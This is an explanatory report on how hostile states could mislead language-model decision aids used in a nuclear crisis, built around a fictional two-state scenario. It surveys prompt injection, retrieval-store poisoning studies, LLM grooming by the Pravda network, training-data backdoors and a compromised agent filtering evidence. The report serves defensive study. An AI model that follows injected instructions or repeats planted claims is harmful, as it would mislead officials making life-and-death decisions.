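# Manipulating language-model decision aids through poisoned inputs in a nuclear crisis

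## What is a language-model crisis adviser, and are any in use?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use language models to search, sort and summarise documents, and some commanders want similar help with strategic decisions. A crisis adviser is a language-model system that summarises information, assesses it or recommends actions for officials in a crisis, but does not make the decisions. In a nuclear crisis, it would condense intelligence reports, news, social media posts and the other side's public statements into a summary short enough for a leader to read in the time available.

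The other side writes some of the material given to a language-model crisis adviser and can influence more of it. A hostile government could try to change the advice by planting text that is likely to reach the adviser. If this worked, leaders might expect an attack that isn't coming or miss a real one. There is little direct evidence from nuclear settings, and much of the argument about the danger rests on experiments from other fields.

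### Advice, warning and authority

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and systems through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. US doctrine gives it five functions, listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an Arms Control Today article by a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to apply AI to intelligence. Force management covers the assignment, training and upkeep of the forces. Planning produces the options. Situation monitoring is the collection, assessment and sharing of information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that come before an order, and force direction carries the order out. A crisis adviser would be used in situation monitoring and in the consultation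 before a decision.

Admiral Richard Correll now heads US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, and he would help to advise the President on using them. Before he took the job, he wrote in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that a recommendation would probably weigh the President's security objectives, the posture of the forces, the consequences of using them against those of not using them, and the effects on the vital interests of the United States and its allies. Radar cannot measure most of these factors, so officials in that consultation have to judge what the other government intends, what it fears, and how it would react.

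Warning sensors have a narrower use, which is to detect a launch and track where it is going. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe early-warning systems in which rule-based software identifies a missile launch and its path from sensor data, and human operators validate the result. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites a newer example, software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by analyzing an object's speed, shape and altitude. She argues more broadly that detecting a launch is a different task from working out what it means, which takes political and military context that an AI system may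 lack.

An adversary might be able to mislead a language-model adviser that reads documents just by publishing one, whereas fooling a radar requires altering a physical signal or breaking into the equipment.

US doctrine treats nuclear command and control as an exercise of the President's authority, and orders run from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the military commands. Advisers, human or machine, are not part of that chain, but they influence what the President believes. Shanahan notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning of an incoming attack, but may have days or weeks in other crises. A system that reads documents is most useful in the slower crises, where it also has the most opportunity to mislead.

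### A fictional crisis

Two invented states, Orvana and Teskia, have nuclear weapons and claim the same strait. On day 1 their patrol ships collide there and 31 Orvanan sailors drown. On day 3 Teskia moves 12 of its 40 mobile missile launchers out of their shelters at a base called Halm and announces an exercise. By the evening of day 4 Orvana's president has to decide whether to put her own nuclear forces on higher alert. If she does, and Teskia is only holding an exercise, its leaders may think she is preparing to strike first. If she does not, and Teskia is preparing to launch, she loses the hours she could have used to move her forces to safety.

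In one version of the story, the exercise is genuine, but someone (perhaps a third country or a faction inside Teskia) wants Orvana to believe that an attack is near. If they succeed, they cause a false alarm. In the other version, the attack is real, and Teskia wants Orvana's president to conclude that it is not. That would be false reassurance, in which manipulation leads someone to conclude that a real danger is absent.

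Orvana's national security staff use a crisis adviser that takes in 1,000 documents a day. All the figures below are invented.

| Kind of document | Number a day | Teskia's hand in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orvana's own intelligence reports | 350 | Indirect |
| Allies' reports and diplomatic cables | 150 | Indirect |
| News, social media and notes on commercial satellite images | 380 | Can write some of it and influence more |
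| Teskian official statements and state media | 100 | Writes or approves all of it |
| Earlier briefings and the adviser's own saved notes | 20 | Only through what earlier documents put there |

Of the day's 1,000 documents, 480 come from places where Teskia can publish without recruiting a spy or breaking into a network. At 500 words each, the 1,000 documents total half a million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 33 hours to read them all, which is why the staff want the adviser.

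### From report 614 to a line in a briefing

Report 614 arrives on the morning of day 4. It comes from a human source near Halm, who heard from a cousin that fuel lorries drove into the base overnight. Software logs the report's provenance, meaning where it came from, when it arrived and who has handled it since. The software then splits the text into passages and files them in a document store. It also computes a long list of numbers for each passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

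At noon an officer asks the adviser whether Teskia is preparing to launch. The system computes a list of numbers for the question too, finds the 20 passages whose lists are closest to it, and copies those passages out of the store, a step called retrieval. Closeness measures how similar the subject matter is, so a passage about fuel at Halm scores well whether or not it is true. Twenty passages can come from at most 20 documents, so the system does not directly use at least 980 of the day's 1,000 documents in this answer.

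The retrieved passages go into the model's context, which is all the text the model is given when it writes an answer. The context also holds the developers' standing instructions, the officer's question and any notes saved from earlier sessions. The model receives all of this as one continuous run of text. Labels, which are also text, can mark which parts are instructions and which are reports. Training makes a model tend to respect these labels, but no hard barrier prevents it from treating a report as an instruction.

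Retrieval may miss information the model needs. Tool use lets the model write a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software then carries out the request and adds the result to the context. Here the model requests a search of past Teskian exercises, and the search returns a table showing that launchers took on fuel in two of the last nine.

The model then writes an answer that includes the sentence "Launchers at Halm took on fuel overnight, which is unusual for an exercise." A staff officer shortens it to fit on one page, and the president reads that Teskia is fuelling missiles at Halm. The cousin's account of lorries entering a base has become a claim about fuel in missiles, and nothing shows that it began as hearsay. No adversary caused this, and human summarisers make the same kind of mistake. But the same process would help anyone who wanted to plant a claim, because it removes the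 reasons to doubt it.

Finally, the adviser saves a note, "Halm launchers fuelled, night of day 3", in its stored memory, a file that the system keeps between sessions and copies into later contexts. On day 5 the note reappears in the adviser's context without report 614 attached, and it looks like something the staff already know.

The versions of ChatGPT and Grok that the Pentagon introduced in August 2026 keep saved files and projects between sessions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Mishra and Reiner expect retrieval and memory to give such systems more information to draw on during long operations. Tracing an answer back to its sources can be hard, however. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom imagines a military system with access to maintenance,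 supply, readiness and deployment records. When asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system produces an assessment that no single document contained. Lee's concern is secrecy, but with a crisis adviser, an official who doubts such a conclusion may also find no one report to check it against.

### Two ways to manipulate the adviser

If Teskia controlled the text of report 614, it could leave the story about the lorries alone and add a sentence telling any AI system that reads the report to disregard some class of evidence. This is prompt injection, which is text inside a document that the model treats as an instruction instead of as information. A model might follow the instruction, whereas a human analyst who came across it would find it very odd and probably report it to security.

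Teskia could instead invent the lorries and add no instruction. This would be fabricated evidence, a false report or document that works by being believed. The model can do everything its designers wanted, retrieving the relevant passage, summarising it accurately and citing it, and the president still ends up with a false belief.

Prompt injection works only if the system treats part of a document as an order, whereas fabricated evidence works even if every reader, human or machine, treats the document purely as a claim about the world. Read that way, an injected instruction would show only that somebody had tried to give the system orders, while the invented lorries would be as misleading as before. A perfect cure for prompt injection would therefore leave fabricated evidence just as dangerous. An adversary could also combine the two, using a false report to supply the story and an instruction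 to suppress whatever contradicts it.

### What is in use

No government has publicly confirmed that a language model briefs its leaders on nuclear decisions. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, though he thought AI was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems. Mishra and Reiner wrote the same month that the AI then entering nuclear command systems was narrow. It consisted of tools for tasks such as detection, translation and maintenance forecasting, which cannot apply what they learn from one task to another. A crisis adviser like the Orvanan one would be much more general.

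There is abundant evidence that the US military uses general-purpose language models in its ordinary work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house platform for commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who said the platform had 1.7 million users out of some 3 million personnel, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. He said roughly 80,000 used such tools at the start of the second Trump administration. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A weekly count cannot exceed a total taken on the same date, so Mazol's number was most likely old. The department had already given the 1.7 million figure at the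 end of August.

People use GenAI.mil mostly for paperwork. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) describes a system for sensitive but unclassified information, which Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend for combat. Some of the paperwork is nonetheless close to what a crisis staff does. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise in Latin America. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, and the Pentagon told Congress that the job usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. An Army team also built an agent (a language-model program that carries out a task in several steps) to produce spot reports for the White House's World Cup task force. The team's leader told a conference that the agent cut the work from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, as MeriTalk reported in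 its article on the Army's tools. These figures measure speed, and don't show how often the output is wrong or how the tools behave when someone is trying to deceive them.

Mazol said that frontier models, the most capable available, would also go onto the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which are even more tightly restricted. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, signed agreements in May 2026 to deploy AI on classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The same article mentions a search for AI tools to track space and missile threats using several sources, including classified intelligence reports. Agahi describes plans by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find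 connections that analysts might miss. These are still plans, but if such a tool enters service, the warning process will use written reports alongside sensor readings, and it will be harder to distinguish detecting a launch from reading about one.

The closest thing to a crisis adviser in confirmed military use is the Maven Smart System, the descendant of Shanahan's old project. Built by Palantir, a US data-analysis company, it combines intelligence feeds and helps staff find and rank targets. More than 100,000 people use it, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper in September 2026. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's model, worked inside Maven during the US-Israeli war against Iran. Agahi also writes that the US military used AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. The strike of 28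 February on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents it as a case of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. Nothing in the case points to planted material, but staff who do not check their intelligence for mistakes will also miss material that an adversary has planted.

Claude's place in Maven is now doubtful. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. According to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, the department then named the company a supply-chain risk and removed its products from national security systems, and Anthropic's efforts to overturn the ban have had mixed results. That article is a commentary strongly critical of the whole enterprise,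 and it is weak evidence of what runs on a classified network today. For the argument about manipulation, which company supplies the model matters less than the model's role in the system, because another company's model in the same role would read the same feeds.

(Readers who look for official documents will find the vocabulary changing. The Pentagon office that supports Maven became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), and US agencies now write "Super Intelligence" for the technologies they used to call AI.)

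Vendors' own material warrants more caution. In 2023 Palantir published a demonstration of its Artificial Intelligence Platform in which a military operator questions a chat assistant about enemy forces and receives possible courses of action. The assistant is very nearly an adviser in the sense used for Orvana, though at a much lower level of command. The demonstration shows that a company can build the interface, but not that the advice is good, that a headquarters follows it, or that anyone has tried to poison its inputs.

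The Central Intelligence Agency has a tool closer to the political side of the job. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the agency had built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. In a crisis, the president of Orvana would want to ask a simulated Teskian leader what he intends to do. An obvious weakness is that much of what anyone knows about a foreign leader comes from what that leader has chosen to say in public. It is not publicly known whether any analyst has used the tool on a nuclear question.

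In a speech reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command, said that AI can help analysts with intelligence assessments and flag signs of change long before a person would spot them. At the strategic level, he said, it can supply decision-support tools and wargaming systems that quickly model missions for leaders. He also said that other states are experimenting with deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns to shape what decision-makers perceive, and that the United States has to protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions. He conceded that the country is "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service, and that agencies often don't share intelligence with each other. The speech describes what the command wants from AI, but it doesn't identify any particular language model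 there or what information one would receive.

Outsiders disagree about how fast this is moving. Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, and they see the command's present openness as a sign of gathering momentum. Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) holds that AI is already entering the intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support around nuclear forces. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes furthest, arguing from contracts and commanders' statements that the AI used against Iran is on its way to "left of launch"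 operations, which attempt to predict or prevent a missile launch. No official has confirmed this inference.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A crisis adviser would be used for planning and intelligence analysis, the areas that Scharre and Depp say come first. Even if the Pentagon gave nuclear AI no priority, language models could still end up writing much of what its nuclear commanders read. The public knows much less about other nuclear-armed states, too little to draw any safe conclusion about their nuclear staffs.

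### What the promises on human control cover

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan describes the agreement as nonbinding and concerned with authorising and executing launches. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step, and the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials who worked on nuclear arms control, calls it only the starting point. The agreement rules out a machine that launches missiles, but Orvana's adviser cannot launch anything. Orvana could therefore sign the same text without changing how its president learns what is happening at Halm.

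Stated US policy is broader. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers advice, so the policy at least touches on the subject.

But the commitment requires a person to be present without specifying what that person has to do. In the Orvanan case, a human is in the loop at every stage. An officer asks the question, a staff officer shortens the answer, and the president reads it. Nobody has to open report 614, learn that its source heard the story from a cousin, or even know that a model drafted the sentence. They could all follow the rule in good faith and still act on a planted claim. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly objects that it is unclear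 what meaningful human control means when decision-makers depend on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has shortened the available time so much that they have to depend on them.

The broad wording, which is the part of the promise that covers advice, also has the fewest governments behind it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States used almost the same phrase about "informing and executing" in a 2022 United Nations paper, but that paper does not mention AI. The US State Department put the wording into a draft of its Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. As Shanahan records, the sentence is missing from the published version, which does not refer to nuclear weapons at all.

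### Why systems outside nuclear command still matter

Shanahan's main argument is that even a strict rule for nuclear command systems would draw the boundary in the wrong place. A decision to use nuclear weapons is supposed to come at the end of a long process, and a very large number of systems feed into it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and these are surrounded by many more networks, sensors and intelligence tools that nobody classes as nuclear. Shanahan expects AI to spread through those surrounding systems because it is useful there. Its outputs will go into assessments that feed other assessments, and the label saying that a model wrote the first draft may be lost along the way. An error introduced by a flawed model or an adversary can spread by the same route. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's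 output despite contrary evidence, makes people less likely to stop it. The leader making the decision may not know that AI contributed to the information.

Even if Orvana banned AI from its nuclear command, including the adviser, text written by Teskia could still reach the president through a chatbot used elsewhere in government. For example, an analyst at the ministry of transport might ask an office chatbot to summarise the week's shipping news, some of which Teskia has written. The summary mentions tankers diverted towards Halm. The analyst pastes it into a routine bulletin, naval intelligence cites the bulletin, and the president's human staff cite naval intelligence.

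That chain has a real counterpart. GovCIO Media & Research notes in its report on Correll's speech that Strategic Command relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. That agency is not part of the nuclear forces. Shanahan singles out large language models as arguably a more immediate and more underestimated risk than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests. At a minimum, he wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

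Shanahan's argument describes possible pathways but includes no measured case in which a chatbot's output changed a nuclear assessment. Each office that handles a claim could also check it. For example, naval intelligence might call the ministry and ask where the tankers came from. Shanahan acknowledges that some of the effects may not differ much from those before AI, when staffs already passed on one another's mistakes. Part of his case is also dated, because he called the models of 2025 too brittle for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions, and models have improved a good deal since.

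Better models do not resolve the rest, though, because the pathway requires only that people use the models and pass on the results, and people are more likely to do both as the models improve. When Shanahan wrote, US agencies were still testing generative AI in pilot projects. A year later, Mazol announced frontier models for the secret and top-secret networks, where much of the intelligence that reaches a president is first drafted.

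## How could planted material reach the adviser?

Planted material is content that an adversary places where the adviser is likely to read it. It must get into the document store or onto a website that the adviser searches, and the retrieval step must then select it. Orvana's adviser copies 20 passages into its context for each question, so a false report ranked 21st does not affect that answer, however convincing it is.

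### Studies of poisoned document stores

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested poisoning, in which an attacker adds false text to a store. They worked out that a planted text must both rank among the retriever's closest matches to the question and lead the model to give the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, since a text that merely repeats the question will match it closely without misleading the model. For each question, the team chose a wrong answer and added five texts supporting it to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. On one standard set of questions, the model gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. The simulated attacker could not see the store and had no access to the retriever or the model.

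Five texts in 2.7 million is about one in 536,000. A large store gives little protection, because nearly all the genuine texts are about other subjects and never compete with the planted ones for a place in the context. Five planted reports would make up 0.5% of the documents Orvana receives in a day, but if all five were about fuel at Halm, they could fill a quarter of the 20 passages behind the noon answer. A good supply of genuine material on the same narrow subject protects a question. Orvana may have hundreds of reports on how many launchers Teskia owns, but only one on what happened at Halm last night.

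The 2024 experiment used models that are now old, and the attacker knew each question in advance. The questions also had short factual answers, such as the name of a company's chief executive, whereas "Is Teskia preparing to launch?" calls for a judgement. Many systems now split documents into passages and score the retrieved passages a second time before passing them to the model. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) re-examines the attack in such systems, where a planted passage can be retrieved and still fail. It also proposes how an attacker who expects these steps can write passages meant to survive them and to work for several wordings of a question.

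Attackers may also need fewer texts than before. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a single document that contains no instructions and looks like an update to what the store already holds. Its attacker does not query the target system or know which model it runs on. A crisis adviser would be especially vulnerable to a false update, because in a crisis the newest report often should replace older ones.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026) tested deep-research agents, which plan an investigation, search repeatedly and write a report. A modern crisis adviser would probably work in much the same way. One misleading document raised the average share of reports that endorsed a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. The apparent authority of the source and the style of presentation mattered more than the document's rank in the search results or the number of similar documents, both of which had little effect.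 This suggests that an adversary might publish in bulk to get a document retrieved, but would gain little from extra copies once the agent had read one.

*DRNOISE* (2026) comes closer to intelligence work, where analysts often have to choose between scattered indirect signs and one source who claims to know. In each of its 100 tasks, no document stated the true answer, but an agent could infer it from two separate chains of records that agreed. The researchers then added one plausible document that stated a false answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in four models, and by 48 points in a different agent that used GPT-5.4.

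None of these experiments used intelligence reports or nuclear questions. The researchers also put the false document within the system's reach themselves, so the results measure the damage a document does once it has been planted. They don't measure how hard it would be to plant one in a real government's document store. That difficulty depends on the kind of document.

### The open web and social media

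Anyone can publish on the open web, and officials in a nuclear crisis would probably read it. Erin Dumbacher makes this point in a Foreign Affairs essay, available in translation on the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg. If US sensors detected a threat, she writes, officials would try to confirm it with both secret and unclassified sources. They might look at satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. Military officers, civil servants and political appointees would then decide what to pass upwards and how to present it.

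Planted material must get past search rankings, website moderators and any blocklist the adviser's operators keep, but these filters let a good deal through. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that sites with user-generated content made up 17–23% of the web addresses that three open research agents retrieved across 176 questions, and 12.1% of citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research. One difficulty for an attacker is that these agents write their own search queries and vary them between runs.

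Reading bad pages does not always change an agent's answer. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's yes-or-no answers with and without Google Search and found that they changed in only 46 of 1,000 cases. In most of those 46, the agent became more accepting of risky medical treatments, often after reading unreliable sources such as personal blogs. Nobody had planted those pages to fool the agent, so 4.6% is closer to a background rate than to an estimate of what a hostile government could achieve.

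### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to feed false stories to chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and counted more than 190 sites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, later counted 150 domains and 49 target countries, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Daily Declaration (2025) noted that the group considered this figure too low because its sample left out some of the most active sites.

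The sites copy almost all their content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to a NewsGuard report summarised in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed the German edition and traced 80% of its sources to channels on the messaging service Telegram. The German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. That averages about 730 a day, but by this June the rate had fallen to about 100.

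Hardly anyone reads these sites. The Decoder cites traffic data that put one of them at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project suspected that the network was writing for language models. This tactic, now known as LLM grooming, involves flooding the web with text so that the models will absorb and repeat it.

Intent is better documented for a different Russian operation. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned company with links to the Kremlin, and Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* describes their contents. One project for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages, plus monthly edits to at least 100 items to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. The documents show what the company wanted to do, or wanted its clients to pay for, but not that any chatbot changed its answers.

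Several groups have tested whether chatbots repeat this kind of material. NewsGuard gave ten chatbots prompts about 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that 33% of the answers repeated them. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. They had given four chatbots 13 prompts in Manchester and Bern, repeating each prompt to allow for random variation. The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers, four of which used it to support a false claim.

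The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims. GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, published the newest test, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), in October. The test uses questions about stories with little or no mainstream coverage and covers Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

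| Audit | Questions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | A mixture of widely debunked claims and obscure ones | 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network |
| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | Two produced a citation of the network |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by a sanctioned Russian outlet | About 17% supported them and 52% rebutted them |
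| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated them |

These percentages do not form a trend, because the audits counted different things. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model attributed it and added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. That is about a third of all Mistral's answers on contested claims and a fifth of Claude's, still well above the previous year's 5%. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of similarly confusing repeating a claim with flagging it. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, and that it chose obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards.

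The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the Pravda sites because of data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds the Pravda version and little else. All 34 citations of the network came in answers to narrow prompts, most of them about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. If the network had groomed the models, its sites should also have appeared in answers to broad questions. Alyukov and colleagues also note that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which doesn't look like an effort to find and fill gaps.

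This is a good argument against the idea that Russia has reshaped chatbots' answers in general, but a weaker one against manipulation through retrieval. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill some gaps in reliable coverage without aiming at them, and the team accepts that another campaign could target such gaps deliberately. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may already be doing so. Lawfare describes how Storm-1516, a disinformation operation, passes false stories through so many fringe outlets that AI systems repeat them, though nobody set out to corrupt those systems. The evidence fits both explanations if the network supplies the falsehood and chatbots retrieve it because reliable coverage is lacking.

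The data-void explanation is reassuring for most people, who seldom ask very specific questions about obscure events, but a crisis staff asks them all day. No newspaper has covered whether lorries entered Halm overnight, so the low figure from 2025 probably applies least to an officer who asks about it.

"Grooming" also covers two routes that work at very different speeds. Text that reaches a model through training has to be online before the developer collects the data, often months before anyone uses the model. Developers can filter the data at that stage, and *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing the Pravda domains from the model's training data. Text retrieved through search can work on the day it appears. In a crisis that began four days ago, a story about last night's lorries can reach the model only through search or a document feed.

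An adversary who prepared years ahead could still poison the adviser's training data. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warns of poisoning that stays inactive until a crisis or a particular phrase sets it off. He cites research in which as few as 250 documents were enough to give a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Making a model react to a trigger is a different task from making it treat a false story about a missile base as true, although Centrum.cz describes the same research as showing that 250 documents can get information into a model.

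Hershkovitz also concludes that the Pravda operation "successfully poisons AI training data". His strongest evidence is a count of more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, about four-fifths of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. The count is good evidence that the material has reached a source model developers use heavily, but it does not show that models learned the claims, and the 2025 audit gives some reason to doubt that they did.

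Blocking a list of 191 known sites almost eliminated them from Claude's searches. They appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and in one with it. GDI had expected blocking to help, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, possibly because the claim had already spread to sites that were not on the list. The count was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, and the sample was too small to show a difference either way.

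### Official statements by the adversary

Teskia needs no special access to get its own statements read. Orvana's staff have to collect them to understand Teskia's public position, and will copy them onto a secret network themselves. Classification therefore gives no protection against these statements, and the only useful safeguard is a label identifying who made each claim.

A model can omit the warning that a claim is unconfirmed. GDI asked Claude and Mistral whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russia's defence ministry had announced its capture, but GDI found no mainstream coverage because the capture had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes, citing the ministry without any warning. When the testers asked Mistral the question eight times, its answers ranged from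 finding no evidence of a capture to presenting it as settled fact. An officer who asks only once cannot tell how much the answers vary.

This case is a close civilian parallel to the Orvanan problem, since a model repeated a defence ministry's wartime claim about military positions as fact. The language of the question may also affect the answer. An audit described in 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* tested DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, on questions about the war in Ukraine. The model supported Russian propaganda in 29% of its answers in Russian, while all its answers in English and Ukrainian were at least partly correct.

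A forger can also invent a statement. Dumbacher cites a fake 2022 video in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and a 2023 one in which President Putin appeared to announce full mobilisation. In Orvana's crisis, a third country could publish a fake video of Teskia declaring war, without Teskia's knowledge. Staff can check such a video against official channels, but a transcript may already be in the document store by the time they finish.

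### Human sources, captured documents and allies

Planting a report in Orvana's own intelligence stream is much harder. Teskia would have to control a source, deceive an honest one, or leave a document where Orvana would find it. Hershkovitz describes the most elaborate version, in which agents inside foreign laboratories or contractors insert poisoned data by hand, and notes that this merges with ordinary espionage. Intelligence officers filter incoming reports by checking each source's access and track record and looking for a second account.

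Teskia could get around much of that checking by staging a real event. If it drove empty fuel lorries into Halm at night, the cousin in report 614 would honestly describe what he saw, and his account would pass a check on his truthfulness. A satellite photograph might confirm it. No false statement would enter the store until a person or machine wrongly inferred from the lorries that missiles had been fuelled.

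Captured documents are more persuasive because the enemy seems not to have meant anyone to see them. In 1943 British intelligence exploited this by leaving a corpse carrying false invasion plans off the coast of Spain, where German agents obtained copies. Inside a government, classification limits who can add a report to the store, but a secret marking may similarly make a planted report look more trustworthy.

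An ally's report comes with little information about its source, because governments protect their sources even from friends. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, German intelligence passed on claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claims in his speech to the United Nations, although US intelligence had not been able to question the defector properly. Curveball later admitted that he had made them up. He seems to have acted for his own reasons, but a hostile government could plant false claims the same way, by deceiving whichever ally checks its sources least carefully.

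Allies also make circular reporting more likely, where one claim returns through several channels and looks like independent confirmation. Suppose an Orvanan officer shares report 614 with two allies, and both mention the lorries in their own summaries. Retrieval then returns three passages about fuel at Halm because all three closely match the question. If nothing records their common origin, a model may treat one cousin's story as three independent reports. Secrecy makes this worse because each government removes the details that would show where the claim began.

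No published experiment has given language models planted reports from human sources, captured documents or allies. The nearest evidence comes from the tests with authoritative-looking documents, which involved ordinary web research.

### Summaries written by other models

Teskia needs access only to something another model reads to influence the summary that model writes. Demos found that 31% of the answers it studied used the sanctioned Russian outlet's narratives without attribution. Such an answer, like the story of the tankers bound for Halm, could end up in a government bulletin, and blocking the outlet's website would not filter it out there.

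An earlier model can also hide evidence by leaving it out of what it collects. Hershkovitz warns that AI agents with constant access to an organisation's internal data could become a new kind of insider, and that an adversary who compromised one could use it to filter what the organisation sees. Orvana could use this method to cause false reassurance without writing a false report. An agent that left out every mention of fuel deliveries would give the adviser genuine documents that pointed to the wrong conclusion.

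Classification does very little to keep out planted material if the first summary was written outside the secret network. It may even hurt, because officers have less reason to question a text that comes from their own system. The practical filter is to keep a record of its source attached to each claim, so that the adviser or an officer can trace it to the Russian outlet or the cousin near Halm.

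### What a closed network keeps out

Hershkovitz argues that adversaries can influence a classified model without breaching a classified network. He mainly means through public datasets and models that defence agencies adapt for secret work, but the point also holds for documents. Analysts on closed networks need foreign news, translations of speeches and notes on commercial satellite images, so somebody has to import them. The checks on imported files typically look for malicious software and handling problems, and cannot detect false claims in a translated editorial.

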